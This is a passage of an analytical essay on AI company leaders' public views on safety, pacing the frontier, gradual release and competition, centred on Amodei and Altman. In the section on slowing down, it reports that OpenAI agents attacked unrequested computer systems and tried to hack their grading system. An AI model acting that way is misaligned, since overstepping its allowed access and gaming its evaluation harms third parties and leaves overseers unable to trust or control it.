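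Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unconvinced. Amodei concedes that a company can encourage better practices without being the leader, which weakens the case for trying to lead. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little gain in other companies matching them. He likes the recruitment story but points out that candidates may praise a practice to get hired.

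The case for building anyway depends on how much higher or lower the probability of catastrophe would be without Anthropic, so an estimate of the probability alone can't settle it. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's example reduces the risk or how much the extra competition adds to it. If its example reduced the risk by three percentage points but the competition added five, the world would be worse off, however sincere the company was.

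The claim that others would have built the technology anyway is also stronger now than in 2019. Hao argues that Chinese companies, and even most Silicon Valley investors, invested heavily in language models only after ChatGPT. By 2026 several companies were close to the frontier, and Anthropic's departure would not have stopped them. But Amodei's earlier work helped create this competition.

Anthropic also had money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. After the Bartlett interview, the campaign group Control AI had similarly complained that companies which thought their products might kill everyone were shaping the rules.

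Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Hubinger said in September 2026 that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. These statements are compatible, because Anthropic could believe the problem is solvable without having a solution. But if the lack of a plan isn't a reason to stop, it is hard to know what would convince the company that AI can't be built safely.

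### Slower, but no pause

In an earlier interview quoted by the LessWrong user Sodium, Amodei said he warned about AI's risks "so that we don't have to slow down". He wanted companies to invest in safety early enough that they could keep developing AI. He added that if models became much more powerful and alignment methods didn't improve, he would tell everyone, including China, to stop.

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words. He describes a turbulent "rite of passage" in which humanity will receive "almost unimaginable power" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and he counts AI companies among the dangers. The "trap", he writes, is that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very difficult to restrain (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*,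 thought the remedies more valuable than the warnings. Other readers objected that Amodei had dismissed people with higher estimates of the risk as "doomers" with a quasi-religious view, when some of them had careful arguments.

By September Amodei wanted to slow down, and he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to hack the system grading them. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. His change of mind is consistent with the condition he had set earlier, but it also means safety work had fallen behind, which Anthropic's approach was supposed to prevent.

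Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. His second essay, of 30 November, turns these proposals into an outline for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and control over the general pace. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take longer between steps to check each model before using it to develop the next.

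Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. For legislation, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

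Those few months also limit how long a company or a country can wait alone. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said he still worried about a race with China, especially if the two sides were equally matched, and saw no conflict between that worry and his support for limits on chip exports. His 2026 plan depends on the same reasoning. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing it, so he wants to keep the export controls while negotiating with China. But China may see little reason to slow down under an arrangement meant to keep it behind.

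## Sam Altman and other founders and investors

Bartlett interviewed Sam Altman on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and The Logan Bartlett Show released the conversation the next day, 14 May 2024. About 15 of its 46 minutes were about the new model and OpenAI's business, and more than ten were about Altman's life. The chapter on his personal and professional challenges is longer than the chapters on interpretability, regulation, safety and fast takeoff combined.

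Business Insider's *Sam Altman says he can't go out to eat in public anymore* (2024) reported that Altman told Bartlett he had expected OpenAI to become important, but hadn't thought this would stop him going out to dinner in his own city. He called it "a strangely isolating way to live". He also talked about November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him for not being "consistently candid" and took him back within a week. He said he had been in an "adrenaline-charged state" and hadn't eaten or slept much.

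That week also matters for safety. OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit with a duty to humanity rather than to investors, so it was supposed to be able to overrule the chief executive. When it did, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and the board gave way. In his reported answer, Altman describes how the week felt but doesn't address whether anyone could overrule him now.

Two newsletters summarize more of what he said, though summaries are weaker evidence than a transcript. According to Podnews Insider's *Sam Altman talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI*, he preferred general models that can reason about many subjects to models trained for a single task. He also expected that AI would make programmers much more productive and that demand for computing infrastructure would grow substantially, and all of these views have held up well.

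### AGI, takeoff and regulation

The chapter on AGI describes it as "a continuous journey". Altman had described it similarly two months earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, where he said it was more useful to ask when AI would gain particular abilities. He expected "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade, possibly sooner. AI already meets that description, but the wording was so vague that the forecast was almost certain to come true.

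If AGI arrives gradually, promises that depend on its arrival are hard to enforce. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other careful project that comes close to building AGI first. Without an agreed definition of AGI, nobody can tell when OpenAI would have to do this.

Bartlett and Altman spent less than two minutes on fast takeoff. In a February 2023 essay, Altman had argued that the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If researchers waited many years, the world would keep building faster chips. Whoever then found the right method could immediately apply it to a huge stock of computing power, and AI might improve very suddenly. Starting early would use up the spare computing power gradually.

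This argument is hard to reconcile with Altman's plans. By early 2024 he was reportedly trying to raise trillions of dollars to make more chips, which would leave more computing power available for a sudden jump. Starting early also gives researchers less time to solve alignment, so the argument works only if the slower takeoff makes up for the lost time.

Altman made his fullest comments on regulation that month on another podcast, All-In, a few days before the Bartlett interview. Business Insider quoted him as saying that the most advanced systems would be able to cause "significant global harm" in the not-so-distant future. He wanted an international agency to make sure companies tested these systems properly, and preferred an agency to fixed laws because AI changes quickly. He also said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach".

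An agency can update its tests more easily than a legislature can amend a law, but governments would first have to agree to create the agency, which could take years. Altman supported such an agency, but that August OpenAI opposed a California bill that might soon have taken effect and would have required safety plans for the largest models. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the matter.

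The chapter on how safety should work lasts a minute and a half, and Altman's 2023 essay gives more detail. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*, he wrote that OpenAI would release models more cautiously as they became more powerful. He thought independent checks before training and limits on the growth of models might eventually be necessary.

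On the day the interview came out, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on how to control AI smarter than people, left that week and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing models step by step *iterative deployment*. According to Podnews Insider, Altman told Bartlett that this was safer than developing AI in secret because users' feedback reveals problems early. Millions of people will try things that no team of testers would think of. If the model is still fairly weak, the faults they find do little harm, and the company can fix them before it builds a stronger one.

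Altman also thinks society needs time to adapt. In Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), published two weeks before the Bartlett interview, he said OpenAI wouldn't be a good neighbour if it built AGI in a basement while the rest of the world walked along blindfolded. Releasing weaker models first lets people who use them judge for themselves what a stronger one might do to their jobs or their children's schools, and it lets governments start writing rules before an emergency.

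This depends on each model being only a little stronger than the last. A release schedule can't guarantee that, because how much stronger a model gets depends on its training. The faults of weak models must also resemble those of strong ones, which Yudkowsky doubts. And the company has to be willing to stop selling a popular product if users discover something alarming.

The main objection to gradual release is that it speeds up rivals. A successful product shows competitors what is possible and investors that it makes money. Competitors can also study the model's answers and use them to train their own models. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, and within months Google had rushed out a competing chatbot. Gradual release gives society more time to prepare only if the warning it provides is longer than the time lost to faster development.

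A defender of OpenAI could reply that rivals would have caught up anyway, since researchers change jobs and publish their findings. Secrecy might also let one company get far ahead without anyone outside knowing. But a company could take a middle course and show a new model to governments and outside testers before deciding whether to sell it. This gives some of the warning with less commercial excitement, though the company loses the revenue and the feedback from millions of users. OpenAI needs that revenue to pay for its next models, so it would have a reason to release models even if the safety argument were wrong.

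Altman was considering even smaller steps. RoboNuggets' *I watched Sam Altman's first interview post GPT4o launch* reports that OpenAI hadn't decided what to call its next major model and might improve its models continuously instead of holding big launches. The prediction was about half right, because OpenAI gave GPT-5 a big launch in August 2025 but later also released intermediate versions with numbers like 5.6 and 6.2.

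### Altman since the interview

Altman has become friendlier to open models. In early 2025 he wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, but that some colleagues disagreed and changing this wasn't the top priority (Fortune, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just drawn enormous attention with a cheap model that anyone could download. OpenAI released open-weight models that August. Gradual release is harder to defend for these models because a company can't recall them.

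Altman's support for an international body has become more specific. Gizmodo reported that in June 2026 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an organisation that could help the world coordinate, including by "slowing frontier development when needed". Two months earlier, Altman compared another set of OpenAI policy ideas to the New Deal. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, replied that ideas that required such large political changes wouldn't come about by themselves. According to Fortune (2026), he called them "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" and suggested that the industry put its lobbying money and skill behind the ideas.

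That summer Altman also criticised people so frightened by AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". TechRadar presented this as direct opposition to Amodei. Altman was worried that a few powerful companies might control AI. That worry can be a reason to support open models, but it is also a reason to be suspicious when a leading company asks for strict rules.

In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its new model, Astra, because of concerns about cybersecurity. This is roughly what Altman had promised in the 2023 essay, where he wrote that OpenAI might change its release strategy significantly if the risks grew. In early September, shortly before Astra was due, he said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". "Take our word for it", he told the interviewers in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), promising "much,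 much, much more capable models" soon. But gradual release was meant to let people see AI's progress for themselves, so that they wouldn't have to take a company's word for it.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman quickly backed him. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He promised, as Anthropic had, to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), so Altman may not have been reacting only to Amodei's essay. He accepted that the change would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*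 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

Outsiders can check whether the evaluators get their access, but a promise to slow down is harder to check without knowing how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two months after Altman's statement. It may have slowed down, but the release date alone can't show that.

### Other founders and investors

The episode notes for Bartlett's other guests mostly list subjects rather than answers. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI discussed possible regulation and open source in January 2023. The previous August, his company had helped release Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. Users soon learned to switch off the filter that blocked sexual images, and the company had no way to switch it back on. Two months after the interview, Mostaque signed the open letter calling for a pause. The letter applied only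 to models more powerful than GPT-4, which makes his signature easier to reconcile with the release of Stable Diffusion.

Bartlett's February 2023 episode with Jason Warner and Jacob Effron of Redpoint had a chapter on why people care about open source. A business can adapt an open model to its needs, run it on its own computers and keep using it if the supplier raises prices. These are good reasons for a customer or investor to care, but none is about safety. Warner left Redpoint soon afterwards and co-founded Poolside, which builds AI models for programming.

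Aaron Levie's May 2023 interview covered both "AI doom" and whether start-ups or established companies would win. Levie runs Box, which stores and manages documents for businesses and adds AI to its products largely by using other companies' models. The second question is urgent for a company like Box. Established firms already have customers and their data, while start-ups can design a product around AI from the beginning, and neither advantage has much to do with whether the underlying models are safe.

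Josh Wolfe's interview in August 2024 raised the ethics of AI and defence. His firm, Lux Capital, has invested in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In defence, a product's purpose may be to harm an enemy, so aligning a system with its user's wishes doesn't settle whether anyone should build it. Supporters of military AI often argue that hostile countries will build it anyway. AI companies make much the same argument about their rivals. The weakness in both cases is that each side's preparations give the other a reason to hurry.

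Bartlett's 2025 interview with Bret Taylor kept to business, though Taylor was unusually well placed to answer questions about safety. He became chairman of OpenAI's board after Altman's firing, and in May 2024 he became the first head of its safety and security committee. He also runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. Among the later episodes, the one with the executive coach Joe Hudson comes closer to discussing safety.

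### Two meanings of competition

Competition in these interviews nearly always means rivalry for customers, and an investor wants to know who will win. It can also mean a race that makes companies less careful. Everyone may lose that race, including people who never bought anything from the companies.

Competition for customers can make products safer if the faults harm the customers themselves. A business will avoid a chatbot that leaks its documents, so the maker has a reason to fix it. The incentive is much weaker if the faults harm other people, such as if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Most customers would never notice whether a model could do this.

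The launch that brought Altman onto the podcast may have involved both kinds of competition. OpenAI announced GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference, an obvious way to compete for attention. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and that some employees were unhappy about it. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. If the employees were right, competition for customers had, within a few days, become a race that reduced safety.

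Altman had thought about competition to develop AGI, although no chapter of the Bartlett interview is about it. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that he expected the road to AGI to be a "giant power struggle", and OpenAI's charter warns of a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions.

The two meanings also conflict in law. Antitrust law protects customers by stopping competitors from agreeing to produce less or delay their products, and an agreement to slow down AI could look very similar to that. Amodei therefore wants the American government to let rival companies discuss safety without legal risk. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and that its closest existing guidance for agreements between competitors covers only sustainability.

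Some people saw the call to slow down as a competitive move. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Berkowitz doubted that companies with so much money at stake would hold back if their competitors might not. An agreement would therefore need a way to catch cheats. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point in July about a proposed international forum for AI, an idea attributed to Altman at a G7 summit. Inspectors can visit an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but companies train AI models inside data centres, where outsiders can see very little.
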